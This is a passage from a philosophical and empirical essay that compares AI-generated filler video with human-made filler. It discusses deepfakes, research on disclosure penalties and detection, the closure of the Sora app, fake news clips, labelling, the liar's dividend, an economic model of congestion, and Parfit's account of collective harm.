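The case against AI is stronger when videos copy real people's faces and voices. After OpenAI released Sora 2, people used it to make videos of dead public figures, including Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr., and Li and Banks note that the families had to fight to protect their relatives' dignity. Users also made cartoon versions of George Floyd's death, according to an article from the newsletter Garbage Day that Sherwood News published. Special-effects teams could already recreate a dead actor on screen, as they did with Peter Cushing in the 2016 *Star Wars* film *Rogue One*, but that took a studio's money,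 and the studio had his estate's permission. An impersonator needs little money, but viewers can see that the person is an impersonator.

A visual-effects artist who made the same video of King by hand, for the same purpose, would wrong the family just as much, though AI lets more people make one. The wrong is using someone's face without permission, so the cat clip, which shows nobody's face, doesn't involve it.

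### AI labels and enjoyment

Someone who dislikes an AI video may dislike its content or the fact that AI made it. Asking people whether they prefer AI or human videos cannot separate these reasons. Experimenters therefore use matched cases, as Rachels did. They show everyone the same thing and change only what they say about its origin.

*Defending Humankind* (Millet et al., 2023) reports four experiments on art with 1,708 people. Participants liked the same work less, thought it less creative and felt less awe if they believed that AI had made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans) reports 16 experiments on creative writing with more than 27,000 people. Telling readers that AI had written a text lowered their ratings by about 6% on average.

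So people do rate things lower for their origin alone, but not by much. Six per cent is far smaller than the difference between a funny clip and a dull one. That figure also comes from reading, and the penalty for filler video could be larger or smaller. Hardly anyone expects awe from a cat on a kitchen counter, which suggests a smaller penalty. But it could be larger because part of the joke is that a real cat did this to a real glass, and a viewer who learns there was no cat loses that part. An obviously unreal cartoon would lose nothing in this way, whether a person or an AI made it.

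If there is a similar penalty for video, viewers who see the man's AI label enjoy his clip a little less, so the earlier assumption that viewers enjoy both cat clips equally is slightly wrong. He could restore that enjoyment by removing the label, but only because viewers would then be mistaken about what they were watching. He incurs the penalty by being honest, so it is odd to hold it against him.

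### What Reddit users say they dislike

Experiments record people's ratings but rarely their reasons. Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments that used the phrase "AI slop" on six Reddit forums between January 2023 and October 2025. They sorted them into themes, and one comment could count under several.

| What people wrote about | Times coded |
|---|---|
| Visual faults, such as merged bodies and misspelt signs | 108 |
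| Cruelty, abuse and other immoral content | 92 |
| Enjoyment | 68 |
| Plots that make no sense | 63 |
| Feeds full of repetitive videos | 43 |
| False or misleading content | 39 |
| Lack of a human maker | 35 |

Most of the complaints about the videos themselves, such as a plot that makes no sense, would apply equally to a human-made video. Only the last row is about origin, and its figure may be too high because Li and Banks also counted words like "generic" and "uncanny" there, which describe the video at least as much as its maker.

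But some of those 35 were clearly about origin. Users who approved of the message of an AI picture about accepting transgender children still wanted a human artist to redraw it. Another user compared AI slop with "Elsagate", a notorious wave of human-made children's videos, and reluctantly agreed that even those had more "artistry and effort". This user preferred a human maker even when the content was awful, a preference that has no moral basis according to the equivalence claim.

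It is more surprising that some people enjoyed slop, because the search picked up only comments containing an insult. Some users said they never skipped an AI slop video. Others called the cats cute or were pleased to find a clip that taught them something. One user's favourite kind showed people falling off a ride on a cliff. A few defended what they liked by saying that it couldn't be slop, since slop is bad. Participants in the Columbia meeting similarly thought that some content dismissed as slop has real value for its makers and viewers, according to Weedon and colleagues.

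These counts don't measure what share of viewers enjoys slop. People who are content with a video have little reason to write "AI slop" on a forum about bad AI, so fans are probably more common among viewers than in these counts. The visual faults come from generators of 2025 and earlier, and Li and Banks expect some of these complaints to fade as the tools improve. If they do, dislike of a video's AI origin will make up a larger share of the remaining complaints.

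In twelve comments, users expressed nostalgia for an older YouTube where, as one put it, people posted a video "because they were doing something". No doubt some did. But people remember the channels they loved and forget the rest, so these users are comparing the best of the old site with whatever the feed shows them now. This mistake is common in arguments about AI video. The right comparison for a forgettable AI clip is a forgettable human clip, and the old YouTube had low-quality videos too, including Demand Media's how-to videos and Elsagate.

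### Why Sora closed

OpenAI's Sora app was close to a public test of whether people want AI videos. The app, launched at the end of September 2025, let users generate clips with Sora 2 and scroll through a feed of only such clips. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. On 24 March 2026, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would shut the app down.

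By then many users had already left. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that the app grew to about a million users, then fell to around 500,000 and never recovered. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, describes these as daily users. Sacra reports that monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to about 1 million in February.

The fall in users has more than one possible cause. People may have tried a feed of pure AI video and found that they didn't want it. Garbage Day had said much the same before the closure, describing a wave of curiosity, then boredom, and finally an app full of obsessives and trolls. MWM, a company that sells data on apps, instead blames the strict limits that OpenAI placed on the generator after disputes over deepfakes and copyright. If MWM is right, people left because they could no longer make the AI videos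 they wanted.

Sacra offers another explanation, that people were watching AI videos on TikTok and Instagram, where billions of users already had accounts. The melodrama about the ginger cat reached a huge audience without anyone having to install a new app. If Sacra is right, we can learn little about AI video from Sora's failure, which mostly shows how hard it is to start a social network.

People were still posting on the app at the end. Coignion and colleagues recorded 3.3 million public videos on its feed over 54 days between February and April 2026. That is about 61,000 a day, or roughly one for every eight daily users if the app still had nearly half a million.

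OpenAI's decision to close the app was separate from users' decision to leave. The *Wall Street Journal* put the app's cost at about $1 million a day. A higher figure of up to $15 million a day also circulates, but Android Authority traces it to an estimate *Forbes* published in November 2025. Even the lower figure comes to at least $2 a day for each remaining daily user. If advertisers had paid the American YouTube rate of $5 to $7 per thousand views, each user would have had to watch about 300 to 400 clips a day to cover that cost. TikTok doesn't have this problem with the ginger cat, because one person paid to generate the clip once and everyone else only watched it.

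OpenAI also had more profitable uses for the same computers. Boing Boing quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that it needed to concentrate computing power on "automated researchers" and companies. A week before the announcement, another executive told staff that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The Decoder also cites copyright trouble and a worry inside OpenAI that low-quality videos made for engagement would damage its brand. For these reasons, OpenAI might have closed the app even if it was fairly popular.

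Apps for human-made video have failed too. Quibi, which offered short, expensively produced shows with famous actors, launched in April 2020 and announced its closure about six months later. Few people would take that as evidence that viewers dislike human-made video. Sora's failure is some evidence that few people want a separate app with only AI clips, at least a restricted one, but it is poor evidence about whether they mind seeing an AI clip among human-made ones.

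### Videos for toddlers

Adults can skip a clip they dislike, but a two-year-old mostly watches whatever comes next. A child that young has no idea what AI is, so an AI label can't help the child, though it may help a parent.

Elsagate is an alarming human-made precedent. In 2017 parents and journalists noticed that YouTube carried huge numbers of videos in which Elsa from *Frozen*, Spider-Man, Peppa Pig and other familiar characters gave each other injections, became pregnant, or suffered violence. Some had got past the filters of YouTube Kids, the company's app for children. Many of the videos were cheap animations, and others starred adults in costumes. YouTube closed Toy Freaks, a channel with more than eight million subscribers on which a father filmed his two young daughters in situations that many viewers found distressing.

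The AI videos in Li and Banks's sample have very similar plots. A cat in a nappy poisons other animals and grinds them into meat to sell. Male characters become pregnant. Commenters asked why the makers were sexualising the cat people, and users worried that slop carried no age restriction. If a toddler watches a cartoon animal being poisoned, it probably makes no difference to the child whether an animator or a generator drew the poison. The human-made video is much worse for the children who appear on camera.

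AI toddler videos may contain mistakes that human-made ones don't. Li and Banks mention a generated sign that read "expror" instead of "exit". An adult would recognize the mistake, but a child who is learning letters can't. Even a lazy, tasteless person making an alphabet video by hand will get the alphabet right. The maker of a generated one has to check it, and careful checking seems unlikely on a channel as prolific as JoJo Funland. A checked AI-generated alphabet video would teach the letters as well as a human-made one.

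Direct evidence of lasting harm is hard to get for either kind of video, because no ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign young children to watch Elsagate videos. The best-known experiments used ordinary television. In 2011 the psychologists Angeline Lillard and Jennifer Peterson had 60 four-year-olds spend nine minutes watching SpongeBob SquarePants, a fast cartoon, watching a slower, realistic cartoon, or drawing. Immediately afterwards, the children who had watched the fast cartoon did worse at tasks that required self-control and holding things in mind. Lillard's later work suggested that impossible events contributed to this effect more than speed did.

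Generated videos are full of impossible events, such as objects melting into one another and characters changing shape between shots, so they might tire a young child's attention more than a realistic film would. But skilled professionals made the cartoon about the sponge, and the Elsagate videos were hardly realistic either. The experiments tested children within minutes of watching, so they don't show whether any effect lasts. Psychologists have better evidence that toddlers learn less from a screen than from a person who shows them the same thing, which is a reason to be wary of both kinds of video.

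## When viewers are misled about what they are watching

If the man leaves the AI label off his cat clip, many viewers will think they are watching a real cat. A video can mislead people in at least three ways:

- About the event: they think something happened that didn't, or that it happened at another time or place.
- About the maker: they think a person filmed or drew something that came from a generator, or they credit the wrong person.
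- About backing: they think a reporter, a doctor or a news organisation stands behind the claims and would correct a mistake.

Viewers can be misled about who is presenting a video without being misled about its content. If a generated presenter reads out a real broadcaster's accurate forecast, viewers may mistake the presenter for a real person but still learn whether to expect rain.

People who make filler by hand mislead viewers in all three ways. Someone who puts a kitten beside a python and then rescues it lies about the event, as does someone who posts old flood footage with yesterday's date. People who upload a stranger's clip as their own lie about the maker, and a freelancer who has never iced a cake can write as a baking expert. In 2012, animation students in Montreal posted a realistic clip of an eagle snatching a toddler in a park. Millions watched it, and the college soon explained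 that the eagle was computer animation.

If the man and the students both let viewers believe in an animal that never existed, they mislead them in the same way, even though the students needed training, software and plenty of time and the man only has to write a sentence. The woman would be doing something similar if she trained her cat to push the glass and called it an accident.

### Expressive and deceptive slop

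Most AI filler probably isn't meant to fool anyone. Mantzarlis (2025) argues in *A tentative taxonomy of AI slop* that most slop is not misinformation because it "typically doesn't present itself as genuine". The article appeared in The Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception.

The taxonomy quoted by Weedon and colleagues divides slop by form into expressive and deceptive. Expressive slop shows its maker's idea in "a captivating but overtly artificial form", usually with a prominent label. Deceptive slop doesn't advertise that it is synthetic, and may be easy to debunk yet still "potentially believable when you quickly scroll past it". Either form can be made for social and political ends or for money. The melodrama about the ginger cat with human fingers is presumably expressive slop made for money.

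Obviously unreal pictures fool few people, whether AI or humans make them. A Los Angeles Times column, reprinted in The Star as *Everyone complains about 'AI slop,' but no one can define it*, says viewers are unlikely to believe an AI video of ostriches driving a delivery truck. Viewers in the 1990s did not think Coca-Cola's computer-animated polar bears were real either.

The line between expressive and deceptive video is blurry, since a clip that looks absurd to one viewer may convince another. Weedon and colleagues also warn that platforms sorting huge numbers of clips can rarely tell what a maker intended. But the distinction applies just as well to human-made filler. A hand-drawn cartoon is expressive and a staged rescue is deceptive, so the taxonomy sorts videos by honesty rather than by whether AI made them.

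### The coup in Paris

The fake news clip that earned the teenager in Ouagadougou €7 is a clear case of deceptive slop. He posted it on TikTok on 9 December 2025 and on Facebook soon afterwards, according to an interview with the news agency AFP in Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025).

Nordstrom (2025) describes the clip in an explainer for the broadcaster France 24. A reporter for "Live 24" stands in front of the Eiffel Tower while police lights flash, a helicopter passes overhead and a soldier keeps watch. She says that unofficial information suggests a coup led by an unnamed colonel, and that President Emmanuel Macron "may have been deposed". There was no coup, nobody filmed the scene and Live 24 did not exist, so the clip misled viewers about what had happened, who had made it and whether it came from a real news channel. The words "unofficial"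 and "may have" added false caution by making the report sound like the work of a careful journalist.

An African head of state who saw the video was alarmed and messaged Macron to ask what was happening in France. Macron's staff reported the video to Meta, which owns Facebook and replied that the video broke no rules. The video was still up three days after Macron learned of it, with a small label saying that it might have been "digitally created or altered to seem real". It disappeared later that day. AFP reports that the teenager deleted it himself after French journalists began contacting him.

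He told AFP that his main aim was money. He had settled on fake news because it drew more traffic than his other subjects, but his Facebook page did not yet qualify for advertising income. After the publicity, at least five people contacted him about coaching in AI video, for which he charged €10 an hour. If each of them bought an hour, he would make about seven times what the clip earned. He also said he wanted "to scare people" and had no regrets about publishing falsehoods about France, because French media had done the same about the Sahel.

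A teenager without AI could have told the same lie by putting the words "coup in Paris" over old footage of riot police, and he would have been equally to blame if a president had believed it. But a fact-checker who finds the original of recycled footage can show people where and when it was really filmed. A generated scene has no original, so the checker has to establish that the channel, the colonel and the coup don't exist. That was easy in Paris, which is full of journalists, but would be much harder for an invented massacre in a remote village.

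### AI "news" channels

A coup in a capital city is unusually easy to check. Stan (2026), in *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*, describes channels that make less dramatic claims, such as that companies are fleeing California, shops are running out of food and teachers are quitting in large numbers. CNN debunked one channel's claim that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in the state. Some of the videos have had hundreds of thousands of views.

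People built this business without AI. Mantzarlis recalls that "fake news" originally meant sensational headlines that people knew were false and posted, typically on Facebook, for an easy profit. In 2016, young people in the Macedonian town of Veles ran dozens of websites with American-sounding names and stories that pleased supporters of Donald Trump. Their motives were much like those of the teenager in Ouagadougou.

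AI makes deception about who is behind a channel more convincing. The Veles sites consisted mostly of text that their owners had copied or made up. An AI-generated channel can have a presenter, a studio and footage from the scene, so it looks as if it has a staff and a reputation to lose. But the lie about Walmart would do the same damage if a human actor read it out.

### Frankfurt on bullshit

The people who run these channels may not know which of their stories are false. In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls such people bullshitters and distinguishes them from liars. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose without caring whether it is true. Some of what he says may be true by luck, but he hides the fact that he doesn't care either way. Frankfurt thought this indifference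 made bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying.

By this standard the coup clip was a lie, because the teenager knew there was no coup. But he chose his subjects for the views they drew, which is closer to bullshit. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten alarming stories about California and posts them all unread is a purer case of bullshit, because he doesn't care whether they are true.

Human filler fits the definition too. Demand Media chose the butterfly cake article for its search terms, not because anyone knew a good way to make the butterflies. The newspapers that copied the story about bat-winged people on the moon don't seem to have cared much whether it was true. Frankfurt was writing about people, and he mentioned advertising and politics, where skilled people work hard on their bullshit. Indifference to truth therefore gives no reason to rank AI filler below human filler,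 and neither does low effort.

Still, somebody had to write each sentence that Demand published, and that person had a chance to notice if it was wrong. On an automated channel, a false sentence can reach a large audience before anyone has read it. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether his statement is true, but the owner of such a channel may not even know what the statement is. The owner is still responsible, as a factory owner is for goods that nobody inspects. But there is one fewer chance to catch mistakes, so we should expect more of them to be published.

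### How well people recognise generated video

Deception about the maker works only if viewers can't tell who or what made the video. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) and *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2025) each report a recent experiment with ordinary viewers. Runway's *The Turing Reel* reports the company's test of its own video generator. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, gave nine generators the first frame of real crisis footage and asked reviewers to judge the results. Random guessing would be right half the time in the first three tests.

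| Study | Viewers | Clips | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 973 US adults | 18 each, silent, of everyday scenes, half of them generated | 62.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 people | 36 each, half of them generated | 60% |
| Runway | 1,043 people | 20 each, five seconds long, half of them generated | 57.1% |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 reviewers, who could also answer "uncertain" | Wars, disasters and other crises | 60.3% for generated clips, 71.9% for real ones |

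Accuracy varied widely between generators and between subjects. Liang's reviewers recognised only 45.1% of clips from the generator Kling and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0 as AI-generated. In Runway's test, people were right about faces, hands and human actions 58% to 65% of the time, but about animals and buildings only 45% to 47%. Guessing would have been more accurate for animals, which suggests that the man's unlabelled cat video would fool many people.

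Runway announced that over 90% of its participants could not reliably tell the difference, which makes people sound worse at this than they are. To count as reliable, a participant had to get at least 15 of the 20 clips right. Someone who is right 65% of the time would fail that test about three times in four. The participants' average accuracy, 57.1%, is a better measure of how well people can tell the difference.

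Xue and colleagues also asked people how sure they were of their answers. The lowest-scoring quarter got 45% right but were 62% certain on average, while the top quarter got 82% right and were 67% certain. These groups probably differ less in ability than in score. With 18 clips each, luck alone would give equally skilled people scores with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 14. Still, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. This matters because overconfident people were also more willing to share clips they took for human-made.

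Viewers do better in some experiments. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers watched pairs of real and synthetic clips and reliably picked out the synthetic one. But a feed doesn't show people a real clip beside the generated one for comparison.

People scrolling through a feed are also not asked to decide whether a clip is AI-generated. An eye-tracking study, *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), found that just knowing a clip might be AI-generated can make viewers look for mistakes. People scrolling on a bus are therefore probably worse at spotting AI video than people in an experiment. Even on OpenAI's Sora app, where every clip was AI-generated, some users forgot this. One comment quoted in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) reads "Genuinely forgot I was watching Sora and thought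 this was real".

However, a feed includes clues that these experiments leave out, such as the account's name and other people's comments. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on an AI-generated recording about the war in Sudan. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Most commenters distrusted the posts, but mainly because the story clashed with their politics. Judging posts this way is not a dependable defence, since it would also lead people to accept a fake that suited their politics.

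None of these studies shows whether AI filler deceives people more often than human fakery does. To find out, researchers would have to test staged and miscaptioned clips in the same way. People would probably do badly, because real footage of an old flood, captioned with a false date, contains no visual mistakes to find.

### What labels do to belief

If viewers can't tell that a video is AI-generated, a label could inform them. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on 7,579 Americans in 2023, using misleading AI images rather than video. Every label made people believe the post less, but the average effect was small, at 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. A label reading only "AI-generated" did little to stop people from wanting to share or like the post. Adding a warning that the image could mislead lowered belief further.

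A video can keep much of its influence even when viewers are told plainly that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake, a fake video in which someone appears to say or do something. In two experiments, a local official appeared to admit taking a bribe, and in a third, a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Without a warning, about 87% of viewers judged the person guilty because of the video. When a warning said beforehand that this particular video was fake, between 47% and 56% still judged the person guilty because of it, as did about half of those who accepted that it was fake.

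Participants may have let a confession that nobody made influence them because the official and the influencer were fictional, and they treated the deepfake as a scene in a story. Viewers still judge a film villain guilty when they know the film is made up. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they can't rule out explanations of this kind. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, by Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), 1,250 people in Britain watched a fake witness accuse a politician of a hit-and-run, in a story that was also fictional. The warning again reduced the video's influence but didn't remove it.

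Labels also get lost. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, cites a Euronews report on a made-up story about the arrest of a French aid worker in Burkina Faso. The original YouTube video carried a notice saying it was fiction, but the notice disappeared as people reposted the story on Facebook, TikTok and X, where it had millions of views.

Labels on AI content can also help people who deceive without AI. In the survey reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labelling the AI images made participants more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, perhaps because they assumed the platform would have labelled anything untrue. The labels made them less likely to believe true claims that came with AI images. If lawmakers require labels only for AI content, a person who reposts old flood footage as new could gain credibility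 from the label on someone else's AI-generated flood video.

### Doubt about real footage

AI-generated video harms people who believe false footage. It also harms people who film something true, because others can now dismiss their footage as AI-generated. Researchers call the advantage this gives to dishonest people the "liar's dividend".

*It's getting harder but not impossible to film, verify and preserve* (2026), from the human rights group WITNESS, which works with video, gives an example from Minneapolis, where federal agents shot and killed a resident named Alex Pretti. Someone used AI to make an image from the real footage clearer and more dramatic, and the altered image then helped people discredit the authentic evidence. Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, says that "you just need to cast doubt". In March 2026, social media posts cited an "AI video" as proof that Israel's prime minister,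 Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Tuquero, a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated the claim "Pants on Fire". Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact* points out that checking a fact can be slow and expensive, while dismissing a true report takes almost no time or money.

There is some evidence that people have begun to doubt real video. In the crisis study, viewers judged real clips to be AI-generated 22.8% of the time. Clark and Lewandowsky also put their warning on a genuine recording. In one experiment, the share of viewers who judged the official guilty because of the recording fell from 90% to 66%. In the influencer experiment, the share fell only from 83% to 79%.

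Clear labels may not stop AI videos from making viewers doubt human-made ones. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 100 people in two groups. One group watched clearly labelled AI videos, and the other watched human-made videos. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The people who had started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic and less confidence in their own judgement. The study was small, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

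How much doubt is reasonable depends on how common convincing fakes are. Liang's reviewers judged 71.9% of real clips and 33.9% of generated ones to be real. A viewer of the same ability who judges a clip of an explosion to be real will be right 99.5% of the time if one such clip in a hundred is generated, but only 68% of the time if half are. Real footage of an explosion is therefore much weaker evidence when fakes are common, even though the person who filmed it has done nothing differently.

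People dismissed real footage before generative AI. Some have said for decades that NASA filmed the moon landings in a studio. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, conspiracy theorists claimed that grieving parents on television were actors. But those claims required a large secret plot, which put most people off. Someone who says "that's AI" only has to suppose that a stranger made the video on a phone, and everyone knows that people do this. Photo-editing software had already made people distrust striking photographs, but convincing fake video remained expensive. Human fakery therefore probably never cast this much doubt on ordinary footage, though nobody took comparable measurements in the 1990s.

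The damage has limits. Gregory also thinks Minneapolis showed that video can still establish what happened. Footage of the same event filmed by several people from different places is much harder to dismiss than a single clip.

### Objections to AI and objections to lying

The worst thing about the coup video is that its maker knowingly told millions of people something false. This is an objection to lying, and it also applies to the false story about Walmart and the pretence that it came from a newsroom. A person who did these things with old footage and a hired presenter would deserve the same blame. AI makes such lies cheaper to produce and more convincing, so there is good reason to worry about how many people will tell them.

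An honest label removes the deception about who or what made a video, provided that the label stays attached and people notice it. If the video also makes no factual claim, it isn't deceptive. This applies to the man's labelled cat and to the ginger cat with human fingers, which hardly needs a label. But a label doesn't correct a false claim, so a video in which an AI-labelled presenter says that Walmart is closing hundreds of stores still misinforms everyone who believes it.

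The doubt about real footage comes closest to being an objection to AI itself. It arises because anyone can now generate a convincing scene, and Wolf's experiment suggests that even openly labelled clips may add to it. But it is a poor objection to any particular clip, because deleting the man's cat video would not give anyone more reason to trust a video of a bombing.

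## What changes when filler is produced in very large numbers

Each extra video cost Demand Media about $30, so publishing one made sense only if it was likely to earn that money back. AI generators remove most of that limit. Someone can therefore accept that each AI clip is no worse than a human-made clip of the same quality and still object to AI filler, because there can be far more of it than viewers can sort through. The MINT Lab review ranks damage to the whole system as the strongest objection to slop, and the badness of a particular item as the weakest.

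### Congestion as a cost to other people

Suppose the man's cat clip reaches 1,000 people who don't care for cats, and each of them takes two seconds to swipe past it. Together they lose 33 minutes. He spent about a minute making the clip, and he has no financial reason to consider their 33 minutes when deciding whether to make another, because he doesn't pay the viewers for their time. Economists call a loss like this an externality, and exhaust fumes are the usual example.

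The woman's clip would take just as much of the same people's time. But if every upload reached 1,000 such viewers, her 365 clips would take about 200 hours of their time in a year, and his 18,250 would take about 10,000.

Both figures are too high, because without the cat clip the feed would have shown those people another clip, and many would have skipped that one too. A filler clip wastes their time only to the extent that it is worse for them than the clip it displaced. But congestion also includes the time people spend searching and checking. A parent looking for an alphabet video may have to watch several before finding one without mistakes, and someone who sees footage of a flooded street has to work out whether the flood happened.

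### Zhang and Zhang's model

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, include congestion in a model of a market for digital goods. A consumer who buys something gets a benefit of

U = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

In this formula, q is the quality of the item, θ is how much this consumer cares about quality, p is the price, and D is the volume of AI content on the market. The last term is a penalty for congestion, where β is how much the clutter bothers people and η is how quickly it builds up. Anyone whose benefit would be negative buys nothing.

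If β and η are both 1, the penalty works out as follows:

| Volume of AI content (D) | Penalty for each consumer | Added by one more item | Penalty divided by D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 0.01 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.0069 |

Because of the logarithm, each new item does less harm than the one before, and the first ten do more than a third of the damage that a thousand do. This might be realistic for someone who has already given up searching by hand and barely notices further clutter, but Zhang and Zhang assume this pattern without measuring it. Traffic behaves differently, since an extra car does more harm on a crowded road than on an empty one. If feeds are like roads, the case against mass production is much stronger than this equation suggests.

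The paper's main proposition about welfare is that cheaper AI can leave people worse off overall. As production costs fall towards zero, competition lowers prices, which helps buyers. But the volume of AI content also rises, and the penalty affects everyone, including people who buy only human work. Suppose the price falls by 1 while D rises from 10 to 1,000. If β is 1, each buyer gains 1 from the lower price and loses 4.51 from the penalty. If β is 0.1, each buyer loses only 0.45 and is better off overall. Zhang and Zhang argue that above some critical value of β, total welfare (consumers' benefits plus producers' profits) falls even though prices are lower.

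The paper's proof has a weak step, in which the people who care most about quality leave the market. By the paper's own equation, those people benefit most from any given video, so they should leave last. In the appendix, the people who care least do leave first. The proposition could still be true, because everyone who stays incurs the penalty.

The proposition is harder to apply to a free feed. TikTok already charges viewers nothing, though they spend time on advertisements, so cheaper production can't compensate them for the congestion through a lower price. They would have to gain in some other way, such as by finding the Welsh sewing-machine video that nobody could previously afford to make.

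In Zhang and Zhang's main comparison, AI more than triples total welfare, from 0.264 to 0.952, mainly because it serves people who had bought nothing before. The share of consumers who buy something rises from 14.4% to 48.2%. Welfare falls only when Zhang and Zhang raise β or increase the volume of AI content past a certain point, and they set β at 2 to get a curve that rises and then falls. Nobody has measured β for an actual feed, so the model shows only that a very large volume of cheap content could do more harm than good.

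### Counting human filler as well

The penalty in Zhang and Zhang's model depends only on AI content. Human-made clips add nothing to it, however numerous or dull they are. Zhang and Zhang therefore assume the difference that the equivalence claim denies, so their model can't be evidence against that claim. D counts the makers who adopt AI, not their clips, so someone who uploads 18,250 AI clips a year adds no more to it than someone who uploads one.

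An easy way to repair the equation is to let D stand for all filler clips, whoever made them. One more clip then adds the same amount to the penalty whether a person or an AI made it. A feed with 10 human-made clips and 990 AI clips would have a penalty of 6.91. Removing all the AI clips would reduce it to 2.40, while removing all the human-made clips would reduce it only to 6.90. AI filler can therefore cause nearly all of the avoidable congestion even though no AI clip is worse than a human one. If the counts were reversed, human filler would cause nearly all of it.

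The warning about welfare still applies after this change. Anything that makes filler much cheaper, whether a generator or a supply of freelancers willing to write for $15, could leave people worse off. But the repaired model gives no reason to judge an AI clip more harshly than an equally bad human one.

A better reason to give AI clips extra weight may be that viewers take longer to recognize them as empty. If viewers need two seconds to dismiss a mumbled slideshow but six to dismiss a polished AI clip, each AI clip causes three times as much congestion. This would follow from the superficial competence that Kommers and colleagues describe, and researchers could test it by timing how quickly people skip. The difference would probably vary a lot, since plenty of human-made filler also opens with a promise that viewers need time to realize won't be kept.

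### The disappearance of middling human work

Zhang and Zhang also predict that human makers of middling quality will vanish. In their model, a person's costs rise with the square of quality, as ½γq², where γ determines how quickly costs rise. AI costs a small fixed amount plus a little for each unit of quality, but its quality has a ceiling, which Zhang and Zhang put at 65% of the best human quality.

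Suppose a video of the best quality, 1, costs a person 1 to make, so γ is 2. With the paper's other figures, AI can make a video of quality 0.65, the highest it can reach, for about 0.13, whereas a person would spend 0.42. Someone slightly better, who can reach 0.70, has to spend 0.49, nearly four times what AI costs. Few buyers would pay much for that improvement, so this person is better off using AI or giving up. Someone who can reach 1 offers quality that AI can't match and may be able to charge for it. The market ends up with AI videos at 0.65, excellent human videos well above that, and nothing in between.

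Filler made by hand lies below the ceiling, so it should disappear too, except where people like the woman with the cat make it for fun. But the prediction depends on makers working either entirely by hand or entirely with AI, and many people film something themselves and let software do the captions and editing. The ceiling is also based on the AI of late 2025, and as generators improve, the gap will move up to better human makers.

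Zhang and Zhang simulated how the change might unfold with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. The number of active human creators fell almost to zero, then recovered to nine, or 18% of the original number. But Zhang and Zhang had used an automated search to choose settings under which some human creators survived, and the search penalised settings under which they quickly died out. The result is therefore not evidence of how many would survive in a real market.

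### Whether one maker is to blame

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that people can't excuse their part in a large collective harm by pointing out that their own contribution is tiny. Each maker of filler can offer this excuse by saying that his own clips take up no more than a moment of anyone's time, even if filler in very large numbers does a lot of harm.

Parfit imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turned a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but the thousand turns together caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks these "Harmless Torturers" act as wrongly as they did in the Bad Old Days, and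 that it is a mistake to ignore small effects on very many people.

A milder example is closer to a video feed. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might save ten minutes but delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. Those delays add up to 33 minutes, which is more than three times what the commuter saved and the same as the time 1,000 uninterested people spent swiping past the cat video. Most people would consider a two-second delay too small to matter, but if they all drive for that reason, they will all sit in traffic every day.

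Parfit considered two explanations of what makes such acts wrong. One is that each person's act does a large total amount of harm, spread thinly. The other is that each person belongs to a group whose members together do great harm. In the book he preferred the group explanation as less controversial, because some people deny that an unnoticeable harm is a harm at all. He changed his mind four years later in *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), an unfinished draft, where he concluded that we never need to appeal to what the group does and should look at the difference each person's act makes.

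The two explanations give different results for a crowded feed. With 1,000 clips in the table above, an equal share of the congestion would be 0.0069 per viewer for each clip, but removing one clip would spare each viewer only 0.001. In his draft, Parfit says to use the smaller figure, which is still not negligible because it adds up to 1,000 across a million viewers. He denied that there is a fixed quantity of blame to share out, so makers can be responsible for less of the harm as their number grows. For example, if two people shoot someone at the same moment, neither deserves just half of a murderer's blame.

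A maker might also say that if he stopped, the feed would show somebody else's filler instead. Parfit accepts this kind of defence when the facts support it. In another of his examples, people pour water into a cart for thirsty men in the desert, and once the cart is full, an extra pint runs over the side. If the feed would otherwise have shown an equally dull clip, the maker's clip has not left viewers worse off. But he can rarely know what the feed would have shown, and sometimes his clip will have displaced one that viewers would have enjoyed.

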